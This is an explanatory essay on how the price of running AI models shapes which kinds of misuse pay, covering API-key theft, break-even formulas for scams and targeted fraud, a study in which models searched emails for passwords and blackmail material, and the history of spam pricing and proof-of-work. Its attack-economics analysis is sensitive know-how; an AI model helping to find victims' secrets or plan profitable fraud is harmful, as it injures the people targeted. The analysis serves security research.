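# How the price of running AI models affects which kinds of misuse happen

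## What it costs to run a model, and who is billed

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce an output, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. Every use takes time on expensive chips, so someone has to pay for it, whether the output is a school essay or a fraudulent email. People who want to do harm with a language model must pay for it themselves or get someone else to pay. How far the cost determines which harmful uses they carry out is an economic question, much like the older question of why there is so much spam.

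Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, which are small pieces of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. A job in which a model reads five million tokens of documents (about forty novels) and writes half a million tokens of reports costs $60 at the prices in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work. The account holder is billed. The same job costs roughly $1 to $2 on rented servers running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker Chinese model whose files anyone can download, based on the hosting companies' rates in Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. If someone runs the job with a stolen key to an Anthropic account, it still costs $60, but the key's owner is billed instead of the thief.

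### Tokens, keys and bills

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, works out a charge by multiplying each kind of token by its own rate and adding up the results:

cost = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

with all prices in dollars per million tokens. Input is everything the model receives, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Cached input is text that the provider has kept from an earlier request and can process again at a steep discount. Output is what the model generates, and it typically costs four or five times as much per token as input.

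Software connects to a model through an application programming interface (API) using an API key, a string of characters that the account's owner generates and that serves as a login. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the provider bills the owner. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers do not limit how many tokens an account can consume and simply tally the use at the end of a billing cycle. The owner may therefore learn of a theft very late. Unit 42 has handled cases in which the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. It calls this kind of theft "token jacking", where "token" means the key and not a piece of text; others call it LLMjacking.

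Subscribers pay a flat fee instead. According to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra, then its top model, in ChatGPT plans at $100 and $200, with a cap on messages. Until they reach the cap, subscribers pay nothing extra for each message, and the provider pays for the computing. On a free tier, the provider pays for all of the computing, hoping that some users will later pay.

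Users of open-weight models need no account with the developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calls a model open if people can download its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. This is a looser standard than open-source software has to meet. The download is free, but running the model costs money. LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Models by DeepSeek* (2026) puts V4.1 Flash at 552 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. That is far too many for an ordinary personal computer, so a user has to rent a large server, buy one, or pay a host by the token. If the user rents or buys a server, the developer does not see the requests and has no account to close.

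A user who chooses an open-weight model over a closed one gives up some ability, though less than one might expect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. Its *Data Insights* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking-related skills.

### Fixed cost, marginal cost and price

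A fixed cost stays the same regardless of use. Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more message, target or attempt. For the developer, training is the main fixed cost and inference is the marginal cost. For an attacker, fixed costs include writing the software and collecting a list of targets, and what the model adds depends on how the attacker gets access to it. A paid API key has hardly any fixed cost, but every request adds to the bill. The cost of a rented server is mostly fixed. An hour costs the same whether the machine answers one request or thousands, so another request is almost free until the machine is full. The $1 to $2 in the example assumes a host that keeps its machines busy with many customers, so someone who rents a bare server for one small job will pay well above that.

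Outsiders can see a provider's list prices but rarely what inference costs the provider. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total does not separate inference from training. Prices for open-weight models are a better guide to cost. Anyone may host these models, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect competition to keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Even so, prices for the same DeepSeek model differ by a factor of two among the hosts that Merge compares.

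Closed models face no price pressure from rival hosts, and their prices vary with what customers will accept. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists a 40% discount for background requests that can wait up to eight hours, and a charge of three times the standard rate for its fastest service. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek doubles its own prices at busy hours. The loss that a victim of key theft reports is calculated at list price, so it may be much larger than the value of the computing the thief used.

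### Threat models and uplift

Whether these sums matter depends on the attacker. Security researchers set out their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which for misuse of AI has to contain at least an actor, a goal, the actor's means and the obstacles. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) assumes a capable criminal group that wants profit over time, of the kind that already runs ransomware or large phishing campaigns. The group has the skill to run or query the best models but is short of money and human working hours, which the paper treats as interchangeable. The paper excludes state hackers on the grounds that states already have the resources they need. A $60 bill would hardly matter to a spy agency with a single target, but a gang paying it for each of ten thousand victims would owe $600,000.

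In the same paper, researchers searched half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. The search cost $1.50 with a conventional scanning tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable language models of early 2025. The language models found about twice as many passwords, with fewer false alarms.

Uplift is how much an AI model raises an attacker's chance of success, or lowers the cost of succeeding, compared with working without the model. Estimating it means comparing two attackers who are otherwise alike, so any estimate has to specify what both know, how long they have, and how much model use they can afford.

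### Prices at the end of 2026

The table gives standard list prices per million tokens. The American models' prices are from late November 2026, and DeepSeek's are the off-peak rates it introduced in September.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
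| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |

The two leading models cost the same, a fifth less than the versions listed before them at $10 and $50. DeepSeek's model costs less than a fiftieth as much as either.

### Cheaper ability, bigger bills

The price of any fixed level of ability has fallen very fast. Epoch AI took the scores of leading models on six benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that the price of matching each score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. In March 2023, for instance, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% on the same set at $0.12 per million tokens.

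These early estimates probably overstate the fall. A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs to reach an answer, and small models that learn by imitating large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says both problems apply to the institute's own earlier work, and estimates a fall of "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. Its main example is a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of them right. That December, a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold over a year at the same rate.

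Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar figure by a more robust method. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, which accounts for some models using more tokens than others. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on the science questions and nearly 12 on competition mathematics. For software repair the factor was just under 5, but this rests on only thirteen data points, too few to be sure that the cost fell at all. They attribute the largest share of the decline, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms. Better hardware also contributes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

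The fall is also uneven. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and that of the lowest band by a factor of only 1.7. A science benchmark is an imperfect guide to fraud or hacking, but if the pattern carries over to misuse, work that needs only modest ability was already cheap and has not become much cheaper, while work that needed the best model a year ago is quickly coming within reach of people with small budgets. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a different pattern in token prices, which halve about every 1.1 years in the cheapest class of models and about every 1.55 years in the middle class. Du puts the overall drop since 2020 at around 600-fold.

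The second trend is that the best models use far more tokens per task. They generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they increasingly work as agents, which use tools and check results over many steps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running whichever model is currently best has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as tokens got cheaper. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of running the best model rises tenfold. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one of its models at high effort on a set of visual puzzles. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was recently doubling about every month.

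Agents are expensive partly because every turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that this makes the bill grow with the square of the session's length. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. Ten steps then take 55,000 input tokens in total (1,000 for the first, 2,000 for the second and so on up to 10,000). A hundred steps take just over five million, which costs $40 at Fable 5.2's input price. Caching removes most of this cost. If the provider bills everything but the newest text at the cached rate, the same input costs less than $2, before any storage charge. Developers are also trying to make agents use fewer tokens, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

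### One email and one long run

A short, personal email might take 500 tokens of input, for the instructions and a few facts about the recipient, and 300 tokens of output. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input costs 0.4 cents and the output 1.2 cents, for a total of 1.6 cents. The same email costs about a fortieth of a cent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A million such emails would cost $16,000 on Fable 5.2 and about $255 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

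*Claude Fable 5*, a page on the price comparison site ModelCompare, assumes that the agent uses 12,000 tokens of input and 600 of output per step. This is a guess at a typical step, and it suits software that trims old history. A run of 1,000 steps then takes 12 million tokens of input and 600,000 of output. Without caching, that costs $120 on Fable 5.2 ($96 for input and $24 for output) and $2.16 on DeepSeek's model. If 11,000 of the 12,000 input tokens in each step come from the cache, the costs drop to about $34 and $0.54. At $120, one attempt by the agent costs as much as writing 7,500 emails with the same model.

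## When an attack pays for itself

Someone who attacks for money will go ahead if the expected gain is greater than the cost, whether that cost is 1.6 cents for an email or $120 for an agent's run. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) explains that the attacker has to average the gain over every attempt, including failures, and count the cost of finding victims and turning access into money.

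### The break-even condition

If an attack on one target succeeds with probability q, and a success is worth V, the attack is worth q × V on average. For example, a fraud that works on one person in a hundred and brings in $30 each time has an expected gain of 30 cents per target.

From this the attacker subtracts the cost of the inference used on that target, c_model, and every other cost that comes with the target, c_other. Contact details, time spent checking the model's output and the cost of moving the money all fall under c_other. Multiplying the remainder by the number of targets, N, and taking off the fixed cost, F, gives the profit:

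profit = N × (q × V − c_model − c_other) − F

The attack breaks even when the profit is zero, which happens when

q × V = c_model + c_other + F ÷ N

The right-hand side is the break-even value, the expected gain per target at which the attack covers its costs. As the number of targets grows, the fixed cost per target approaches zero, but the inference cost per target stays the same. If the bracketed part of the profit formula is negative, adding targets increases the loss.

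An attacker also has to count the expected punishment, which is p × L if the police catch the attacker with probability p and the attacker would then lose L. This works like a cost per target if each extra victim adds to the risk of being caught, and like a fixed cost if the risk is the same after one complaint as after a thousand. If the victims' police can't reach the attacker, p may be close to zero.

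The term c_model is what the attacker pays, which may be far below the list price if the access is stolen or free. The value of q depends partly on the model, since a better one may succeed more often. A more expensive model is worth its price only if it raises q × V by more than it raises c_model.

### Two invented cases

The numbers in both cases are invented. In the first, a bulk scam has an expected gain of $0.30 per target and costs other than inference of $0.10. In the second, a fraud against companies succeeds once in a hundred attempts and brings in $50,000 when it does, so the expected gain is $500 per target. Inference costs $5 and other costs are $100. The table leaves out fixed costs and punishment.

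| Case | Expected gain | Other costs | Inference | Left per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk scam, expensive inference | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.50 | −$0.30 |
| Bulk scam, cheap inference | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| Company fraud | $500 | $100 | $5 | $395 |
| Company fraud, inference at ten times the price | $500 | $100 | $50 | $350 |

The bulk scam loses money if inference costs $0.50 per target, but at $0.05 it makes $15,000 for every hundred thousand targets. The company fraud is worth running at either price, because a tenfold price rise takes only about a tenth of the profit.

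Dividing the money available for inference by its present cost shows how far the price could rise before an attack stopped paying:

largest tolerable price rise = (q × V − c_other − F ÷ N) ÷ c_model

The bulk scam with cheap inference would lose money if the price of inference rose more than fourfold ($0.20 ÷ $0.05). For the company fraud, the price would have to rise more than eightyfold ($400 ÷ $5). The price of inference therefore matters where inference is a large share of the cost and the margin is thin. A thin margin alone isn't enough. A gang that pays human callers $0.28 per target to earn $0.30, and spends $0.001 on inference, is barely profitable, but the price of inference could rise twentyfold before the gang lost money.

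Falling prices can also make an attack profitable without any new technique. The bulk scam becomes profitable once the cost of inference falls from $0.50 to below $0.20, a factor of 2.5. If the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Epoch AI very roughly estimates, that takes five to seven months. If the attacker stays with the cheapest class of model and gains only from its falling token price, which halves every 1.1 years by Du's estimate, it takes about seventeen months. Both figures hold only if the victims and their banks do nothing in the meantime.

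### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

The idea that attackers choose their methods by cost is older than language models. Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010, and many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction came to harm each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by how the cost of an attack grows with the number of people it reaches. Reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more in a scalable attack, such as bulk spam or a virus, but twice as much in a non-scalable or targeted attack, because each person takes separate effort.

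A mass attacker has no reason to limit the number of attacks. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley as concluding, at the workshop where he presented the paper, that "you attack everyone as often as possible." A targeted attacker has to choose whom to attack, and reaches far fewer people for the same money. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, and assumes that it just broke even. For the same $2,800, an attacker who spends one hour on each target, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people.

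A targeted attacker reaches fewer people than a mass attacker, so to earn as much they need a higher success rate, richer victims, or both. If they reach a ten-thousandth as many people and each victim is worth a thousand times as much, their success rate has to be ten times as high. Personalising the attack raises the success rate, but not by enough on its own. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, which is 4.5 times the rate. The targeted attacker therefore also has to identify victims worth far more than average. By Herley's figure, only 1.8% of Americans had more than the average wealth, and targeting anyone else would lose money.

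*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

The spam figures also put a ceiling on what personalising bulk mail is worth. The campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Herley calculates that even if personalising each message multiplied the response by 4.5, the extra cost would have to stay below $0.00002 per message. The short email priced earlier costs about $0.00025 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, more than ten times too much. It still costs nearly $0.00006 on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that LM Market Cap lists at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.14 per million output tokens. At the end of 2026, using a model to write to each recipient separately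 is still too expensive for spam with returns this low. Phishing for bank logins or company payments can be profitable at a much higher cost per message, because V is much larger.

### The cost of picking the wrong people

Much of a targeted attacker's money goes on people who will never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking it yields a profit. If d is the share of viable people in the population, C the cost of an attack and G the net gain from a viable target, attacking everyone pays when

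d > C ÷ (G + C)

This is the same break-even condition as before, with d in place of q and G + C in place of V. If one person in a hundred is viable, the net gain from each viable person has to be at least 99 times the cost of an attack.

When attacking everyone isn't profitable, the attacker has to guess who is viable, which is hard when viable people are rare. In Herley's 2016 paper, an attacker needs one success in every twenty attempts, and one person in 10,000 is viable. The attacker has to find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest, and few such features exist. The same problem explains why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria, which is the question in the 2012 paper's title. A scammer has to spend time on everyone who replies, and a preposterous story about West African riches drives away all but the most gullible, so the scammer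 spends less time on people who won't send money.

When attacks get cheaper, the number of viable victims worth attacking can grow far more than proportionately. Herley models an attacker who ranks a viable person above a non-viable one nine times out of ten. If attacking even the most promising 0.1% of the population loses money, the attacker does best by going after only 0.19% of the viable victims. If the limit is the most promising 1%, the figure is 5.18%. In the model, a tenfold fall in the cost per target is enough to move the attacker from the stricter limit to the looser one, which exposes about 27 times as many viable victims. That ratio depends on the shape of Herley's example, and the whole cost per target has to fall, not just the cost of inference.

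### Tailored attacks in bulk

By Herley's test, an attack in which a model studies each target is still non-scalable, because twice as many targets need twice as many tokens. But the cost per target has fallen sharply. The $2,800 that paid for 386 hours of work at the minimum wage now pays for 175,000 short personal emails on Claude Fable 5.2, or about eleven million on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This comparison favors the models, since an hour of research should produce something better than one short email, but the gap is so wide that the cost per target would still be much lower after a large adjustment for quality.

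Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that this would change what criminals do. They use a deliberately simple model:

value of an attack = profit per exploit × number of people affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a software flaw. Attackers pay the cost of developing one once, however many users they attack, so they favour popular programs. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so it is usually a poor investment. Attackers with many victims then favour methods that work on all of them. The standard example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The demand doesn't depend on who the victim is or what the files contain, because tailoring it used to take human work.

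Attackers have either treated millions of victims alike or spent months studying one target, such as a bank. They have hardly ever studied many targets closely, but Carlini and colleagues expect models to make that possible. A model could read everything on each infected computer and find what its owner would pay most to keep private. It could also look for easy flaws in thousands of obscure programs that no human attacker has bothered with.

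In their Enron test, the language models found over 600 passwords for $60 to $100, while the conventional scanner found about 300. Less than 5% of what the models flagged was wrong, compared with nearly a third for the scanner. For an attacker who already has the scanner, each extra password costs 20 to 33 cents on these rounded figures. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even value at $0.40 for a password and $4.48 for a credit card number, assuming that a person can remove the false alarms for free. They warn that the result probably doesn't apply to modern email, because people at Enron sent each other passwords far more often than people do now.

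A harder search would have cost much more. The researchers grouped the emails into 150 sets, one per employee, and asked a model to describe everyone each employee wrote to. From one set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that a married employee was having an affair with a coworker, which no keyword search would have revealed. It was the only model that could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If that affair were the only secret worth money in the 150 mailboxes, the blackmailer would have to extract several thousand dollars from one person just to pay for the inference.

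In a test on pictures, the rarity of useful finds also raised the cost of each one. A model searched a million random images from the web and found 12 with real private financial information. At about a cent per image, that is about $10,000, or more than $800 per find. Checking 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws cost $270 and uncovered three serious flaws, in extensions with fewer than a thousand users each.

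Carlini and colleagues concluded that these attacks did not yet pay, though their wording is not quite consistent. They wrote in the abstract that "some" of the attacks were too expensive to scale widely, but in the conclusion that "each" was likely still too expensive to be profitable. They expected falling prices to change this soon, and understated their case by mistaking the yearly fall in prices in Epoch AI's data for the fall over three years.

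Carlini and colleagues support their cost estimate better than their value estimate. They measured what the searches cost, but nobody tried to sell the passwords, and $0.40 each may be too high. Herley's 2016 paper describes markets in which stolen bank logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, and treats most other passwords as worthless. Carlini and colleagues also argue that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model hallucinates, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. That holds when a failed attempt costs nothing. In the test on browser extensions, only 19 of the 54 flaws the model reported were real. A person had to check the other 35 as well, and that labour belongs in c_other in the profit formula.

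### What the same searches would cost now

GPT-4o-mini, one of the two cheap models in the Enron test, still costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens on LM Market Cap's list. An attacker today would use a cheaper model. If gpt-oss-20b needed as many tokens and found as many passwords, the search would cost between $12 and $23, and the break-even value would drop from $0.40 to less than $0.10 per password. The saving is smaller among closed models. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's current small models, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

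The price of searching for secrets has fallen even further, because the search originally needed the best model of its day. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at an average of $6 per million tokens and GPT-4o-mini at $0.26. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the same list prices as GPT-4o-mini, so using it would cut the bill from several thousand dollars to between $100 and $300, or a dollar or two per mailbox. This assumes that DeepSeek's model can do the job, which seems likely because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. One victim in 150 paying a few hundred dollars would then cover the inference. Whether the blackmail is profitable would depend on everything else it involves, including the risk of arrest.

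Only attackers who switch to a cheaper model save money. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other cheap model in the Enron test, averaged $0.18 per million tokens. For its newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, and both prices will double on January 1, 2027. The newer model is much more capable, but an attacker who only wanted to find passwords would be paying for capability they didn't need.

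### Attackers the model fits badly

All of this assumes an attacker who wants money, can estimate the returns, and can collect them. Many attackers meet only some of these conditions, or none.

Some attackers don't want money. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, disruption, the theft of trade secrets and national security as other motives, and set them aside. The formula can still cover these attackers if V stands for the most they would pay for a success. For someone obsessed with a single victim, or a spy agency with a single target, V is high and N is one, as with the company fraudster, so a few dollars of inference make no difference. But if a propagandist wants volume and has a fixed budget, halving the cost per message doubles the number of messages, so the price determines how much propaganda appears but not whether it appears. Herley adds that attackers who don't want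 money often succeed as soon as they get in, because they have nothing to cash out. Their other costs are therefore lower, and inference makes up a larger share of what they spend.

Attackers also misjudge their returns. Herley's attacker can't see in advance who is viable and has to estimate it from past attempts. When victims are rare this becomes circular, because the attacker has to find many victims to learn how to recognise them. People who lose money may eventually stop, but unprofitable attacks can continue if newcomers keep replacing them. Herley also thinks it likely that those who sell tools and infrastructure to other criminals keep much of the money, and these sellers can do well even if their customers never make a profit. The break-even condition is therefore better at predicting which attacks will last than which ones people will try. A well-publicised drop in the price of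 AI could set off a wave of attempts that harm victims even though the attackers lose money.

The formula can account for an attacker who lacks skill or a way to cash out, but either problem limits the effect of price. If the attacker is incompetent, q is close to zero and free inference will not help unless the model also supplies the missing skill. Cashing out is often harder than breaking in. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on money mules, people who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can make one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. If the number of mules limits how much thieves can cash out, cheaper inference lets them steal more passwords but no more money, and the price of a stolen password drops. Infected computers were also worth little. One market that Herley cites paid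 $100 to $180 per thousand, so spending even 20 cents on inference to infect each one would have lost money.

Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", but much of the cost he means comes from finding victims and collecting the money. Models can do some of that work. In one of the tests by Carlini and colleagues, a model navigated the website of a large international bank and filled in a $500 transfer, using about a million tokens, which cost $3. A thief would not have been deterred by that price, but would have been stopped by the second confirmation the bank requires from the customer before sending money to anyone new.

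## Spam, and the attempt to charge for email

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, and each extra message costs the sender almost nothing. Its economics are unusually clear because computer scientists once measured a large spam campaign from inside the network that sent it. Engineers spent years trying to put a price on each email. The obstacles were theft and the burden on honest users, and both arise again with language models.

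### Inside a working botnet

Herley's example of a mass attack, the campaign of 350 million emails, comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The study set out to measure the conversion rate of spam, the share of emails that lead to a sale. Spammers don't publish accounts, so the only direct way to measure it was to sell something by spam. The researchers did this without sending any spam of their own.

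The researchers used Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers under remote control. Storm's operators issued orders from a few master servers. Some of the hijacked computers relayed these orders, and the others sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of the relays in their laboratory and changed the web links in the orders that passed through. Anyone who clicked on a changed link reached the researchers' own copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy accepted no personal or payment details, so the study counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale. The researchers argued that they harmed nobody, since Storm would have sent the same emails to the same people anyway.

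Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, researchers followed 347.6 million pharmacy emails. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, about one for every 12.5 million emails. All but one of the 28 wanted male-enhancement products. The attempted orders averaged close to $100 and totaled $2,731.88.

The eight relays handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign probably took in around $7,000 a day. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam continuously, it would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, with perhaps half going to the pharmacy. That is decent revenue, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that a security expert at IBM had claimed Storm earned.

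The profits were thin. Spammers for hire charged around $80 to send a million emails. At that price the 347.6 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times what they brought in. Kanich and colleagues calculate that, after the pharmacy's share, hiring a sender would have made sense only at a twentieth of the going rate. Since the spam kept coming, they suspect that Storm's operators were sending it for themselves, on computers they had already hijacked. One piece of evidence is that email addresses Storm collected from the hard drives of infected computers later appeared on the pharmacy campaign's mailing lists. If Storm's operators did send the spam for themselves, their main cost was labour, which Kanich and colleagues guess at two or three good programmers. They conclude that spammers with such small margins may be "economically susceptible to new defenses".

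All of this is based on 28 purchases from one campaign, and the number could easily have been 20 or 40 by chance. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other kinds of spam.

### The price of a stamp

The campaign earned $2,731.88 from 347.6 million emails, which is $7.86 per million, or about 0.0008 cents per email. A stamp priced at a thousandth of a cent would have cost the sender $10 per million emails, more than they brought in. Someone who sends 60 emails a day would have paid about 22 cents a year.

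Storm also sent fake greeting cards that infected the computers of people who fell for them. According to *Spamalytics*, CCIED's web page for the project, one card in 265,000 succeeded, so a million cards gained Storm about four computers. One criminal market paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, so those four were worth less than a dollar, while stamps for the million cards would have cost $10.

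More profitable spam, such as mortgage spam, would have survived the stamp charge that would have ruined Storm's pharmacy business. Newspaper reports from 2002 and 2003 suggest that about 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, hundreds of times Storm's rate. At that rate, a million emails would bring 30 responses. A mortgage broker would pay about $50 for each, or $1,500 in total, which is 150 times the cost of the stamps.

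The case for charging was strong because spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) measure this with an "externality ratio", which divides the cost an activity imposes on outsiders (the externality) by the benefit to the people responsible. They estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, largely in wasted time and in spending on servers and filters. Spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, which gives a ratio of about 100 to 1. The true ratio is probably higher, because the revenue is worldwide but the costs are only those in the United States. Each dollar that a charge on email took from spammers would not necessarily save everyone else $100, because firms would keep paying for filters as long as any spam remained.

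### Paying in computation

Few people wanted to pay real money for email. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, thought that a note between friends should not cost as much as a postage stamp. They began thinking about the problem after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They proposed making the sender's computer do some work before the recipient's computer would accept an email.

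The work consists of computing a "pricing function", which must be moderately hard to compute, be easy to check, and take no less work per message when computed many times. In one example, the sender's computer needs ten seconds and the recipient's a hundredth of a second. The computation depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender cannot reuse one result for many emails. Ten seconds hardly matters to someone who has spent five minutes writing a letter, but a computer that needs ten seconds for every email can send only 8,640 a day.

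One of Dwork and Naor's functions requires the sender's computer to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. The recipient's computer checks the answer by squaring it, which takes one multiplication. Finding the answer takes about a thousand multiplications if the prime is as long as they suggest.

Adam Back independently invented a simpler scheme, Hashcash, in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of ones and zeros that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, and keeps changing the number until the hash starts with a required count of zeros. Each digit is zero half the time, so finding k zeros takes about 2^k attempts, or about a million for twenty zeros. The recipient can check the result by computing a single hash. Such schemes became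 known as proof of work.

### How long should the puzzle take?

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), the British researchers Laurie and Clayton tried to calculate how hard the puzzle would have to be. They assumed that every email would carry a puzzle, except for mail sent through mailing lists. They wanted to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, since the best filters of the time already got it down to 6%. Using industry figures, they estimated that the world sent 47 billion spam emails and 25 billion legitimate ones a day, and that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day outside mailing lists.

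One calculation of how long a proof-of-work puzzle must take to deter spam starts with a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants to make $1 a day in profit from it. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email at the time, so a machine had to send 40,000 emails a day. But proof of work would make spam scarcer, and the price could return to the 0.1 cents that spammers had once charged. At that price, a machine would need to send only 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to keep spam from meeting that profit target.

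Laurie and Clayton think it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers. Spammers already sent much of their mail through hijacked machines, and a single virus, MyDoom, had recently infected between half a million and three million. A hijacked computer could solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing. If spammers control a million computers, keeping spam at 1% means limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle has to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

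The same limits apply to honest senders. Laurie and Clayton checked them against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most customers sent well under 60 emails a day, but a few sent many more, and some switched on their computers just to send a batch of emails within an hour.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most emails per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
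| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The percentages for bought computers allow for the fact that spammers would choose machines up to four times as fast as other people's.

The results from Storm, four years later, suggest that 43 seconds is too high for low-value spam. An email that earns 0.0008 cents pays for only about 0.7 seconds on a machine that costs $1 a day. If Storm's operators had paid for their computers, a one-second puzzle would have made their pharmacy business unprofitable. They didn't, so the relevant figure is 346 seconds.

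A puzzle would still have reduced the thieves' income, because a hijacked computer has only 86,400 seconds in a day. With a 346-second puzzle, a million hijacked computers could send 250 million emails a day. At Storm's rate of return, these would earn just under $2,000, compared with about $370,000 for all 47 billion. The puzzle limits how many emails someone with stolen computers can send, and the limit has to be very strict because stealing computers costs so little. Honest bulk senders have to obey the same limit and also buy the extra computers.

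### Charging strangers more

Laurie and Clayton tested a simpler scheme than the one Dwork and Naor had proposed in 1992. In Dwork and Naor's scheme, each user keeps a list of frequent correspondents who don't have to solve puzzles. A bulk sender can pay a fee to an authority that has a secret shortcut for solving them, and the authority can pass the fee on to the recipients. Back similarly objected that a sender might have to solve a puzzle only when first contacting someone. In a mailing-list reply, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) answered that exemptions might change the calculations but would add "lots of complications". Exemptions also help an attacker who can pose as a friend, and Storm already had the address books of the people whose computers it had hijacked.

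In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) accept the case against requiring the same amount of computation from every sender, and propose an amount that depends on the sender's record. More than 95% of the mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious, so a new address starts at about 346 seconds of computation per email. The requirement falls to 50 seconds once the address has sent 50 emails without a complaint, and rises again if the address sends far more than an average user. One email flagged as spam also raises it, and a second puts the address on a blacklist. Liu and Camp calculate that a spammer who sends 1,750 emails in a week would average 317 seconds per email. They give an average of 13 seconds for an ordinary sender, which must be a mistake, since the scheme never requires less than 50.

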